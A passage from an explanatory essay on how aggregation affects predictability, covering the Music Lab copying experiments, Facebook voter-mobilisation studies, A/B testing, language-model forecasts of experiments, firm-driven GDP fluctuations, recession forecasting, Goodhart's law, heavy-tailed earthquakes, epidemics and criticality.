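Copying also made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. This unpredictability was about 50 percent higher in the second experiment than in the first, although the increase was not quite statistically significant (p ≈ 0.06).

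The degree of inequality was much easier to predict than the winners. Every world in the second experiment was more unequal than every world in the first. In one world, the seventh visitor downloaded almost every song, which made the shares unusually equal for a while, but that world finished with a Gini coefficient of 0.33, in line with the others. Copying barely changed the number of downloads per visitor, which was 1.2 when visitors saw download counts and 1.1 when they didn't in the first experiment, and 1.4 and 1.5 in the second. Which song won would matter little to a site owner paid per download, but it would matter to the bands.

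### Why copying defeats averaging

A standard toy model shows how copying can make a share unpredictable even in a large crowd. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. After 700 draws, the share of draws that were red is equally likely to be any possible value from 0 to 100%. Any two draws have a correlation of one third, so by the formula for correlated parts, the share varies about as much as it would with only three independent draws. But the total number of balls is certain, because every draw adds one.

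Someone who can't predict the urn's final share of red balls may still be able to change it. Adding ten red balls at the start raises the expected final share from 50 to 92 percent, while adding them after 1,000 draws changes it by less than one percentage point.

Copying was weaker in Music Lab than in the urn, because people also responded to the music. Salganik and his co-authors measured a song's quality by its downloads in the independent group. They found that better songs did better on average. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

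Suppose someone has to forecast every song's market share in one world of the second experiment. If they guess that all 48 songs will have equal shares, their errors add up to 0.77, out of a possible 2. Knowing the shares in the independent group reduces the total to 0.65, which is only 16 percent lower.

Averaging over the worlds recovers much more of the effect of quality. The songs' average ranks across the eight worlds in the first experiment had a correlation of 0.93 with those in the second. But a real band releases its song in only one world.

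Salganik and Watts ran a third experiment with 2,930 people who were older and more international. Knowing the independent group's choices reduced the error by 38 percent this time, perhaps because these participants listened to twice as many songs, so fewer good ones went unheard. Results from one experiment were almost no help to the executive in forecasting the other. Her error fell by 2 percent when she used a world from the third experiment to forecast one from the second, and rose by 3 percent when she used a world from the second to forecast one from the third. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of the second experiment but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds of the third.

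Real markets have far more songs, as well as advertising, critics and radio. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger there, so hits may be less predictable in real markets than in Music Lab.

### Sixty million people and a voting message

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes a study of every adult American who opened Facebook on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. The researchers randomly assigned these users to three groups. About 60 million saw a message that encouraged them to vote, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the same message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message.

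The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher (standard error 0.17) among people who saw the message with their friends' faces than among people who saw no message. The estimated effect of the message without faces was zero, but with a standard error of 0.28 points, a modest effect is still possible.

The estimated number of extra votes is 0.39 percent of the roughly 6.2 million matched people who saw the faces, or about 24,000. The records covered about 40 percent of registered voters, so the national estimate is about 60,000. This leaves out any effect on users whom the researchers could not match.

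Bond and colleagues attribute another 280,000 votes to the close friends of people who saw the message, but this estimate is less secure. Each close friend who saw the message seemed to raise a person's chance of voting by 0.224 percentage points. When the researchers randomly reshuffled the messages in simulations, 95 percent of the results fell between −0.181 and 0.174 points, so the observed effect is not far outside the range that chance produces.

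### Why millions reveal what one person cannot

An effect of 0.39 percentage points means about four extra votes per thousand recipients. Nobody can identify those four voters, because nobody knows what each recipient would have done without the message.

The effect shows up only in a comparison of large groups. If turnout is p in two groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the difference between their turnouts has a typical error of

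√[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

With a turnout of 74 percent, this gives:

| People in each group | Typical error of the difference |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0 points |
| 100,000 | 0.2 points |
| 10 million | 0.02 points |

With a thousand people in each group, the error is five times as large as the effect, but with ten million it is about a twentieth as large.

Voters are not independent, because rain or an exciting candidate can change the turnout of a whole state. A forecast of total turnout has to allow for such influences. In an experiment, random assignment spreads them evenly over the groups, so they largely cancel when the researchers subtract one group's turnout from the other's. The effect of a message can therefore be easier to measure than total turnout is to forecast. In Music Lab, by contrast, people copied others in the same world, so each world gave only one observation of which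 song would win.

### The repeat in 2012

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment on the day of the 2012 presidential election. They expected a smaller effect, because campaigns already put much more effort into getting people to vote in presidential elections. This time they separately varied a banner at the top of the page and stories in the news feed about friends who had voted.

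Turnout was 74.08 percent among the 14.5 million matched users assigned to both messages and 73.91 percent among the 150,000 assigned to neither. The difference of 0.17 points has a typical error of 0.11, so chance could easily explain it. Almost all of this error comes from the small group without messages. If Facebook had split the same users evenly, the error would have been about 0.02 points, but half of them would not have received the messages.

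Past voting strongly predicts whether someone votes again, so Jones and colleagues adjusted for turnout in 2010. The estimate rose to 0.24 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44. The interval became only slightly narrower, so the result reached statistical significance mainly because the estimate rose. Using the same method as before, they calculated about 90,000 extra direct votes and 180,000 more through close friends. There were more extra direct votes than in 2010, even though the estimated effect was smaller, because Facebook had more users.

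The repeat makes a small positive effect more credible, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is. It also doesn't show how to win an election this way. Each experiment is thought to have added far more votes nationally than the 537 by which George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, but a message that brings out equal numbers of both parties' supporters leaves the margin unchanged. The total is all that matters for raising turnout, but electing a particular candidate also depends on who gets the added votes and in which states.

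### A/B testing

Web companies routinely run smaller experiments of this kind. In an A/B test, the company shows one random group of visitors the current page and another a changed version, then compares a number such as the share who buy something. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Monte Carlo Simulations in A/B Testing* (2024) explains two ways a test can mislead. It can produce a false positive, which is an apparent effect where none exists. With the usual threshold, this happens in 5 percent of tests where both groups see the same page. A test can also miss a real effect, and the chance that it detects one is called its power.

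Suppose 5 percent of a shop's visitors buy something, and the owner wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a change that raises this to 5.05 percent. The test needs about three million visitors in each group. A shop with a thousand visitors a day would need 16 years to fill both groups, while a site with ten million a day would need less than a day. Detecting a rise to 5.5 percent takes only about 30,000 visitors in each group. Large companies can therefore profit from improvements that are too slight for small companies to detect.

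Ronny Kohavi and his colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2009 that only about a third of the changes they had tested improved the measure they were meant to improve. A low success rate makes apparent successes less trustworthy. If 100 of 1,000 ideas work, tests with 80 percent power will find about 80 of them. About 2.5 percent of the 900 useless ideas, or 22, will also look like improvements, so more than a fifth of the apparent improvements will be false.

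Even real improvements tend to look smaller when retested, without any change in the users. Suppose a change has a true effect equal to one standard error. It passes the usual threshold for an improvement only about 17 percent of the time, and when it does, the measured effect is on average two and a half times the true one. This may also partly explain why the Facebook estimate was lower in 2012, though the difference between the two years is small enough to be due to chance.

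Some effects fade. Visitors may click on a new button because it is new and ignore it a month later, so a one-week test can't show how many clicks it will get over a year. Other effects depend on conditions that change. Jones and colleagues mention Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches and stopped working partly because people's search habits changed.

An A/B test can also mislead when one group affects the other. For example, a taxi app might offer half its customers a discount when there are too few drivers. Those customers take more rides, partly by taking drivers from the other half. The test shows a large gain, but the number of rides may hardly change if the company gives all its customers the discount.

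Where these problems are small, a company can influence a crowd without being able to predict what any one person will do. It tries many changes and keeps those that work, and the gains accumulate. The unpredictability of individuals, which Heninger and Johnson expected to hinder a manipulator, therefore matters less when the manipulator can test changes on many people first.

### Forecasting the results in advance

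Testing would matter less if someone could predict the results. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) examined 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The researchers asked the language model GPT-4 to answer as a series of imaginary participants, then compared its average answers under different conditions. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), the model also did well on unpublished studies, which it could not have memorised.

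The final version appeared in *Nature* in July 2026 and claims accuracy similar to that of pooled human forecasts. Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Predictions can be too large and still correlate highly with the real effects. If the true effects are 1, 2 and 3 points, predictions of 2, 4 and 6 correlate perfectly with them. The model is therefore better at ranking messages than at estimating the size of their effects. A researcher who plans a study around an effect twice the real size needs four times as many participants as planned. Human forecasters overestimate effects too, and combining their forecasts with the model's gave better results than either alone.

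The ranking ability is enough to help with manipulation. Bickley notes that GPT-4 could help identify which existing social media posts would most reduce people's willingness to get a COVID vaccine, even if it would not write such posts.

Accuracy drops outside surveys of this kind. A German newspaper report, taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, describes much less accurate predictions for 15 large studies that included field experiments. Experts' pooled forecasts were about as accurate as the model's on these studies, so the results may be harder to predict. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) report 78 percent accuracy on 276 field experiments from economics, but much more difficulty with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *Simulating Public Opinion* also reports weaknesses on gender and in non-Western settings. These failures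 suggest that a model is least reliable where its training text contains few similar people or situations, but none of these comparisons isolates that cause.

The effects of combined influences are also hard to predict. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76 percent of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47 percent of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. A campaigner who knows that two messages work separately can't assume that they work together.

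Further training on real experiments improves models' predictions. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*). In studies the best model had not seen, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36 percent better. This is evidence that the models can apply what they learned to new studies, but not that they can do so if attitudes have changed since the data were collected.

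Predicting individuals remains much harder, as it was in the Fragile Families Challenge. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports that "digital twins", models set up to imitate particular people, do not yet reproduce their views. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* describes a September 2026 study in which 27 models predicted how 1,511 Serbian adults would react to social media posts. The models were right 70.7 percent of the time on average, compared with about 79.3 percent for always guessing the most common reactions. In a simpler test of likes against dislikes, the best models beat chance, with about 65.5 percent accuracy when both answers counted equally. Giving the models more details about each person hardly helped.

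A good forecast of how people answer alone also leaves out the effect of people copying one another. Participants in a typical survey experiment answer alone, as the independent group in Music Lab did. A language model that predicted that group's downloads exactly would still have removed only 16 percent of the error in forecasting a world in the second experiment. After the first few hundred visitors had made their choices, the download counts would have been a better guide to the hits than the model.

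## National economies

A country's gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything it produces in a year. In a large economy it combines the output of millions of firms, so we might expect their good and bad years to cancel out almost completely.

Suppose an economy has a million equal firms, and each firm's output typically strays by 12 percent a year from its expected value, independently of the others. By the 1/√N law, GDP would typically stray by only 0.012 percent. Real economies fluctuate by about 1 percent or more, roughly a hundred times as much. Economists have usually attributed these larger fluctuations to shocks that hit every firm at once, such as wars, inflation and changes in policy. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, argued that these shocks cannot explain most fluctuations, and that a few very large firms account for much of the gap.

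### Why large firms matter so much

Let sᵢ be firm i's share of output. GDP growth is the average of the firms' growth rates, weighted by these shares. If the growth rates are independent and each has a standard deviation σ, firm i contributes sᵢ²σ² to the variance of GDP growth. Adding up the contributions and taking the square root gives

volatility of GDP = σ × √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²).

The sum under the root is the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration. If all firms are the same size, each share is 1/N and the formula reduces to σ/√N. If instead one firm produces 10 percent of output and a million small firms produce the rest, the index is just over 0.01, its square root is 0.1, and GDP fluctuates by 1.2 percent. Nearly all of this fluctuation comes from the large firm.

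American firm sizes roughly follow Zipf's law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which firms ten times as large are a tenth as common. When Gabaix simulated a million firms with such sizes, the square root of the Herfindahl index was typically 12 percent, which makes GDP fluctuate by 1.4 percent. An economy of only about 70 equal-sized independent firms would be as volatile. Volatility falls slowly as firms are added, in proportion to 1/ln N, where N is the number of firms. Going from a million firms to a hundred million reduces it by a quarter, whereas with equal-sized firms it would fall by nine-tenths.

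This argument holds only if large firms are nearly as volatile, in percentage terms, as small ones. Gabaix thinks they are, because a supermarket that joins Walmart becomes exposed to whatever affects Walmart as a whole. *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth* (2024) applies the same reasoning inside a company, where one dominant division can undo the stability gained from having many small ones.

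For the United States, Gabaix used each firm's sales relative to GDP, since a more productive firm also helps the customers who use its products. The square root of the index was 5.3 percent in 2008, so firms with a volatility of 12 percent would make productivity fluctuate by about 0.6 percent. Higher productivity also leads people to work more and firms to use more capital. Gabaix therefore multiplied by 2.6 and got 1.7 percent, about the size of real American fluctuations. The 2.6 is an average of the values from three different models, 1.5, 1.8 and 4.5, so the answer ranges from 1 to 2.9 percent depending on the model.

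### The hundred largest American firms

Gabaix also compared firms' results with GDP growth from 1952 to 2008. Each year he took the 100 largest American firms outside oil, energy and finance, and calculated how much faster or slower each firm's sales per worker grew than the average for the group. He weighted these differences by the firms' sales and added them up. The totals for the current year and the two before it explained about a third of the variation in GDP growth. When he subtracted the average for each firm's industry instead, the totals explained nearly half.

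A ten-week strike at General Motors in 1970 shows how the calculation works. The company's sales in 1969 equalled 2.47 percent of GDP. In 1970, its sales per worker grew 20.5 percentage points more slowly than the industry average, so the strike directly reduced GDP by about 0.5 percent. GDP growth that year was 3 points below its usual rate. The strike directly accounts for a sixth of that shortfall, or about half if wider effects triple the direct effect, as Gabaix's regressions suggest.

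It is hard to tell whether the large firms affected the economy or the economy affected them. Subtracting an average removes a shock that affects all firms equally, but not the extra damage to a firm that is unusually sensitive to it. Gabaix's list of important events includes General Motors in 1974, when rising oil prices hurt sales of cars that used a lot of petrol. His method attributes about a third of that year's shortfall in growth to General Motors, although the oil price was a shock to the whole economy. He called his results provisional.

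Gabaix found that the growth rates of the largest firms had correlations of only 0.02 to 0.07 and concluded that most of the variation was specific to each firm. Most of the variation in the firms' total could still be shared. By the formula for correlated parts, a correlation of just 0.01 would make the total of even a million equal firms fluctuate by 1.2 percent. Some of this correlation may start with large firms, whose troubles spread to their suppliers and customers, so firm-specific and shared causes are difficult to separate.

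The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) calculates that shocks to single firms could account for almost 90 percent of GDP volatility, but it assumes a particular distribution of firm sizes and does not trace the effects of actual events. International comparisons by Di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) offer some independent support, showing that shocks to large firms can help explain why smaller countries and those more open to trade have more volatile economies. Gabaix gives the example of Finland, where Nokia contributed 1.6 percentage points to GDP growth in 2000.

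### How shocks spread through suppliers

A firm can also matter because many others depend on it. In *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (2012), Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues studied how shocks spread through the goods that industries buy from one another.

In a hypothetical economy, 10,000 industries of equal size each have independent shocks of about 10 percent. The industries form a ring, and each buys only from its neighbour. When an industry's supplies fall, its own output falls by half that percentage. A 10 percent fall in one industry therefore causes a 5 percent fall in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on, and the losses add up to 20 percent of one industry's output. Because the shocks are independent, total output fluctuates by 20 percent divided by √10,000, or 0.2 percent.

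Now suppose every industry buys a little from all the others. The losses from each shock still add up to 20 percent of one industry's output, so total output again fluctuates by 0.2 percent. But if all the industries buy their power from a single company, a 10 percent fall in its output reduces every other industry's output by 5 percent. Total output then fluctuates by about 5 percent, and adding more industries doesn't make that smaller.

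These examples illustrate the main result of Acemoglu and colleagues, that independent shocks to industries cause large fluctuations only if some industries are much more important as suppliers than others. The number of links does not matter in itself. An industry can also be important indirectly. For example, the failure of a small company eventually affects everyone if it makes a part that the power company can't do without.

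The two accounts overlap because a company that supplies everyone usually has large sales. Gabaix notes that, under standard assumptions, a firm's sales relative to GDP measure the total effect of a small change in its productivity, so economists can calculate that effect without a map of the network. The map helps explain how the effect spreads and why the firm is large. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi add in *The Network Origins of Large Economic Downturns* that supplier links can make deep recessions much more likely, even if extreme shocks to individual firms are very rare.

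Volatility may also depend on how fast shocks spread. *Shock Propagation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations* (2026) simulates economies of four different sizes and confirms that volatility falls more slowly than 1/√N. But when the simulation includes the economy's adjustment over time, volatility is about 15 percent of what a static calculation gives. If real economies behave like this, static estimates such as Gabaix's could be several times too high.

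### Walmart's sales, from single items to the total

The effect of aggregation on forecasts is easier to see in a single company, where researchers can add up the same sales in many ways. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports on a contest to forecast Walmart's daily sales over 28 days. The data covered 3,049 products in ten stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin. The 5,507 teams had more than five years of past sales, along with data on prices and holidays.

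The score divides a forecast's typical error by the typical change in sales from one day to the next, so lower is better. The table compares the winning team with Croston's method, an older technique for products that often go a day without a sale.

| What the teams forecast | Number of series | Winner | Croston's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total for all ten stores | 1 | 0.199 | 0.900 |
| Each state | 3 | 0.310 | 0.915 |
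| Each store | 10 | 0.400 | 0.923 |
| Each category, such as food | 3 | 0.277 | 0.909 |
| Each department | 7 | 0.365 | 0.971 |
| Category in one state | 9 | 0.390 | 0.941 |
| Department in one state | 21 | 0.474 | 0.987 |
| Category in one store | 30 | 0.480 | 0.940 |
| Department in one store | 70 | 0.573 | 0.983 |
| Product in all stores | 3,049 | 0.966 | 1.083 |
| Product in one state | 9,147 | 0.929 | 1.002 |
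| Product in one store | 30,490 | 0.884 | 0.926 |

The winner's score was more than four times better for total sales than for sales of a single product in one store. Croston's method did almost equally badly on both, because it ignores regular patterns such as busy weekends. These patterns account for much of the daily change in total sales, but random purchases hide them in the sales of a single product. Adding up sales therefore mainly helped forecasters who could use these patterns.

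The scores divide errors by the usual daily change in sales, so they do not show percentage errors. A product that sells about once a day can easily go from no sales to two, while total sales rarely double overnight, and the scores hide this difference. Dividing by the usual daily change is also why products can score slightly worse across all stores than in one.

Better methods helped most with the larger totals. The 50 best teams beat the strongest simple benchmark by an average of 40 percent on total sales, but by only about 3 percent on individual products. Makridakis and colleagues also found that accuracy for individual products fell considerably over the 28 days, while accuracy for most of the larger totals stayed about the same.

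### Forecasting GDP a year ahead

GDP is a far larger total than the sales of ten shops, but economists have a poor record of forecasting its worst years. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, examined forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They defined a recession as a year in which output fell, and found 153 of them, or 12 percent of all the years in their data. This is how the average private forecast performed:

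| Date of forecast | Recessions predicted, out of 153 | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 4.8 points |
| April of the same year | 84 | 2.0 points |
| October of the same year | 118 | 0.4 points |

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did about equally badly. It did even worse in a broader count of its forecasts, reported by BNN Bloomberg (2019), that included economies as small as Nauru. The IMF had projected fewer than a quarter of the slumps in that count by the spring of the year each one occurred.

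In April of the year before, private forecasters wrongly predicted a recession in only 8 of 1,153 cases. They also underestimated strong booms. An and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including late data, models that rarely produce large swings, and the harm a false alarm does to a forecaster's reputation. Leaving out recessions that followed currency or debt crises made little difference.

Part of this record follows from what forecasters try to predict. If there is a 12 percent chance of a recession next year, the best single guess for growth is still positive, and it will be badly wrong if a recession comes. Fortune (2025) explains that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises the US Congress, does not forecast recessions and that its estimates generally return to an expected average. A range is more informative than a single guess. In February, CBO (2026) estimated a two-thirds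 chance that the American economy would grow by between 0.5 and 3.9 percent in 2026. If outcomes follow a bell curve, this implies about a one in ten chance that output will fall, which is close to the historical frequency of recessions.

The comparison with Walmart is somewhat unfair to economists, who forecast a year ahead instead of a month. Annual growth also has no weekly or seasonal pattern to exploit, and it is much harder to forecast than the level of GDP. A forecaster who expects 2 percent growth and sees a 2 percent fall has misjudged the level by only about 4 percent. A forecast that close is accurate enough for a company deciding how much soap to make, but of little use to a government that wants to prevent the recession.

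### The Lucas critique

A government could try to prevent recessions by using relations between aggregates that have held in the past. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas warned that such relations can change when policy changes, because people adjust their plans to the new policy.

Suppose that unemployment is 5 percent when inflation matches what people expected. Each point of unexpected inflation lowers it by one point, because prices rise faster than the wages already agreed, which makes hiring more profitable. For years, inflation varies around 2 percent, and people expect 2 percent. An economist who studies the records will find that

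unemployment = 7 − inflation.

The government decides to hold inflation at 5 percent, hoping to reduce unemployment to 2 percent. In the first year it succeeds. But workers and employers soon expect 5 percent inflation and include it in their wage agreements. Unemployment returns to 5 percent while inflation stays at 5 percent. The old relation between inflation and unemployment was accurate before the government tried to exploit it, but the new expectations have changed it.

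An economist who knew that only unexpected inflation mattered could have predicted the failure. The Lucas critique is therefore a reason to study how people form their expectations, but it does not show that nobody can steer an economy. A policy is more likely to work if people can't easily offset it, as with the French jury reform. Wage bargainers can offset higher inflation just by asking for more pay.

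### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, drawing on attempts to control the money supply, argued that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. This is known as Goodhart's law.

Suppose a central bank notices that a country's yearly spending is always twice its bank deposits. Spending is 200 billion and deposits are 100 billion. The central bank wants to cut spending to 180 billion, so it limits deposits to 90 billion. Customers then move 8 billion to finance companies that the limit does not cover, and continue to spend it. Savings available for spending now total 98 billion, so spending falls only to 196 billion. The central bank has met its deposit target but achieved only a fifth of the cut in spending it wanted.

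Deposits were a useful indicator because nobody had a reason to disguise them, but the limit gave customers and lenders one. In the 1970s, British banks found similar ways around the Bank of England's penalties on fast-growing deposits.

### Why one's own wealth is an easier target

Someone who wants to be wealthy in thirty years also has a goal that depends on an aggregate, and she can pursue it without forecasting GDP. Economists find it hard to predict when a recession will come, but the date barely affects how much she ends up with. Suppose she saves 10,000 euros a year and a recession stops her from saving for one year. Without interest, she ends up with 290,000 euros instead of 300,000, whichever year she misses. If her savings earn 5 percent a year, missing the first year reduces her final total the most, by about 6 percent.

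An individual has options that a government lacks. Finland could not quickly reduce its dependence on Nokia, but a Finn who owned Nokia shares could lower the Herfindahl index of her own holdings by selling them and buying shares in a hundred companies abroad. She can also keep some cash for bad years and change her plans after a recession has started. She may profit from the recession, for example if she owns a discount shop that wins customers from more expensive rivals.

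If an individual investor notices that shares usually do well over long periods and buys some, her purchase is too small to change anyone else's behaviour. But a government that acts on a relation between inflation and unemployment affects everyone who signs a wage agreement, and they may change their behaviour in response.

None of this guarantees she will become rich. Spreading her savings does not protect her from a worldwide slump that hits all her investments at once, and if she borrows heavily, one bad year can ruin her. Her advantage over a government shrinks as her wealth grows, because her purchases start to move prices, competitors and regulators respond to her plans, and she runs out of other investments to spread her money over. If she owned half the firms in the country, her wealth would depend heavily on its GDP.

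## Earthquakes, epidemics and wars

Very large firms make GDP less steady than firms of equal size would, but even a severe recession rarely changes it by more than a few percent. In some other systems, a single event can be larger than all the others in a decade combined. The number of events per year may then be easy to forecast while their total size is not.

### Counting earthquakes and adding up their energy

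Nobody can predict when the next strong earthquake will hit Japan, but the yearly number of such earthquakes worldwide is fairly steady. Infoplease's *Recent Earthquakes Worldwide* lists between 126 and 172 earthquakes of magnitude 6.0 to 6.9 each year from 2000 to 2010, with an average of 146 and a standard deviation of 14. If earthquakes occurred independently at a constant rate, the standard deviation would be √146, or about 12. The ratio of the actual to the expected standard deviation is 1.2, which passes Lexis's test because chance alone would give a ratio between about 0.6 and 1.4 over eleven years.

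The Gutenberg–Richter law relates the number of earthquakes to their magnitude. Earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude, according to IRIS's *How Often Do Earthquakes Occur?* (2025). But each also releases about 32 times more energy than one a point lower, according to the US Geological Survey's *Earthquake Facts and Statistics*. Earthquakes in each one-point band of magnitude therefore release about three times as much energy in total as those in the band below.

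The table combines Infoplease's counts with approximate energies, calculated from the individual magnitudes of the 13 largest earthquakes and a typical energy for each lower magnitude band.

| Magnitude | Earthquakes, 2000–2010 | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and above | 13 | 72% |
| 7.0–7.9 | 154 | 19% |
| 6.0–6.9 | 1,609 | 6% |
| 5.0–5.9 | 17,230 | 2% |
| 4.0–4.9 | 112,224 | 0.4% |

The Sumatra earthquake of 2004, at magnitude 9.1, released over a third of the energy from all earthquakes from 2000 to 2010. The Chilean earthquake of 2010, at magnitude 8.8, released another eighth. These two earthquakes, out of about 131,000, account for about half the total. The Chilean earthquake of 1960, at magnitude 9.5, released about 1.4 times that total.

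Deaths are at least as uneven, because they also depend on where an earthquake strikes. USGS counted 19 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more in 2015, close to the long-term average of 18. Yet earthquakes killed 9,612 people that year, up from 664 in 2014, and 8,964 of them died in a single earthquake in Nepal.

### Sums with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if rare, very large events contribute much of the total or of its variance. In the simplest case, a power law, the chance that an event exceeds a size x is proportional to x^(−α). The smaller the tail exponent α, the more common giant events are. Earthquakes that release 32 times as much energy are a tenth as common, so α is about 2/3. *Rank-Ordering Statistics of Extreme Events* derives the same value for small and medium earthquakes.

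The exponent determines how well averaging works. Among N independent events, the largest is typically about as big as the size that one event in N exceeds. Setting x^(−α) equal to 1/N gives a largest event of about N^(1/α). If α is below 2, events of this size dominate the error in the total. Dividing by N gives

error of the average ∝ N^(1/α − 1), for α between 1 and 2.

If α is above 2, the variance is finite and the usual 1/√N law applies.

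| Tail | Reduction in error from a million draws | Extra data needed to reduce it another tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Thin, or α above 2 | 1,000-fold | 100 times as much |
| α = 1.5 | 100-fold | 1,000 times as much |
| α = 1.1 | 3.5-fold | 100 billion times as much |
| α = 1 or less | No mean to converge to | None would be enough |

When α is at or below 1, the theoretical mean is infinite, and the sample average keeps jumping upwards as the sample grows. When α is below 1, the total is on average only 1/(1 − α) times its largest term, however many terms are added, which is three times for α = 2/3. From 2000 to 2010, the world's earthquakes released 2.8 times as much energy as the Sumatra earthquake alone.

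The Earth cannot produce an earthquake of unlimited size. Sornette and Sornette, in *General theory of the modified Gutenberg-Richter law for large seismic moments*, explain that conservation of energy and the geometry of faults must make the largest earthquakes rarer than the simple Gutenberg-Richter law implies. *Rank-Ordering Statistics of Extreme Events* found an exponent of 1.3 for the 50 largest shallow earthquakes in its catalogue, which would make the mean finite. Plate movement also builds up strain at a nearly steady rate, so the average energy release may be quite predictable over thousands of years.

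A few decades of data are too short to show this. ExplorersWeb's *Almost Five Million Earthquakes Have Struck in the Last 10 Years* reports that only one of the 50 largest earthquakes since 1900 occurred in the past decade. Estimates of the upper limit also depend on when the record ends. *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) notes that the data in an analysis by the seismologist Yan Kagan ended in 2000, during a quiet period, and so did not include the Sumatra earthquake.

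### An epidemic near its threshold

Heavy tails can arise even when no single cause is large. In a branching process, a simple model of an epidemic, each infected person infects a random number of others, R on average, independently of everyone else. If R is below 1, one case leads to R further cases on average, then R², and so on. The average outbreak has

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) cases.

At R = 1, every outbreak eventually dies out, but the chance that it reaches at least n cases first is about 0.8/√n. This is a heavy tail with α = 1/2, so the average size is infinite. Above 1, some outbreaks die out early and others take off. These are the results for outbreaks that start with one person in an unlimited population, if the number each person infects follows a Poisson distribution:

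| R | Average size | Chance of at least 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Practically zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | Infinite | 2.5% |
| 1.1 | Infinite | 18% |
| 2 | Infinite | 80% |

An outbreak in a city eventually runs out of people to infect. If each early case infects two others on average (R = 2) and a million inhabitants mix freely, there is a 20 percent chance that the outbreak ends after a few cases and an 80 percent chance that it infects close to 797,000 people. A forecaster can be confident about the size of an epidemic that takes off, but not about whether it will take off. Real epidemics are less predictable because people who hear of one may stay at home, which lowers R.

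Forecasts are least accurate near the threshold. If a thousand travellers each start a separate outbreak with R = 0.5, the total is about 2,000 cases, with a typical error of 3 percent. With R = 0.99, it is about 100,000, with a typical error of 31 percent. But health officials have more influence near the threshold. Lowering R from 0.99 to 0.98 halves the expected total, whereas lowering it from 0.50 to 0.49 reduces it by only 2 percent.

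### Magnets and fluids at the critical point

The epidemic with R = 1 is an example of criticality, a condition in which disturbances neither die out nor grow out of control, so that correlations span the whole system and fluctuations occur at every size. Physicists first studied it in magnets and fluids. The atoms in a piece of iron act like small magnets that tend to line up with their neighbours. Well above 770°C, the critical point, heat keeps them pointing in nearly random directions. As the iron cools towards 770°C, patches of aligned atoms grow until there are patches of every size. Water turns milky at its critical point, 374°C and about 218 times normal air pressure, because patches of higher and lower density become large enough to scatter light.

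For a magnet in equilibrium, one formula connects its fluctuations with its response to an outside magnetic field:

response = (variance of the total magnetisation)/(k_B T).

The response, also called the susceptibility, is the change in the total per unit of field, and k_B T measures the heat energy available to each atom. In an infinitely large magnet, both the variance and the response grow without limit at the critical point, so the total is hardest to forecast where a small field changes it most.

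In a simplified model, a million atoms each point either up or down. If they are independent, the difference between the numbers pointing up and down is typically about 1,000, or 0.1 percent of the total. If they instead turn together in blocks of 10,000, there are effectively only 100 independent parts, and the typical difference is 100,000, or 10 percent. The fluctuations are 100 times larger, but the response to a weak field is 10,000 times larger, so a person who controls the field gains influence even relative to the noise. The same amplification applies to stray fields and to a rival's magnet.

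Similar transitions can occur outside physics. Lucarini, Pavliotis and Zagli (2020), in *Response Theory and Phase Transitions for the Thermodynamic Limit*, study large numbers of identical units that all tend towards their common average. Researchers also use this type of model to study how opinions form. At a phase transition, the system's response to a small push becomes infinite in the limit of infinitely many units, but the correlation time of a suitably chosen quantity can stay finite. An observer who watches only for the slower recovery that often precedes a tipping point could therefore miss the transition, depending on what she measures.

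### Do systems organise themselves to criticality?

Iron reaches its critical point only if someone sets the temperature precisely. In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed that some systems reach a critical point without such tuning, a process they called self-organised criticality.

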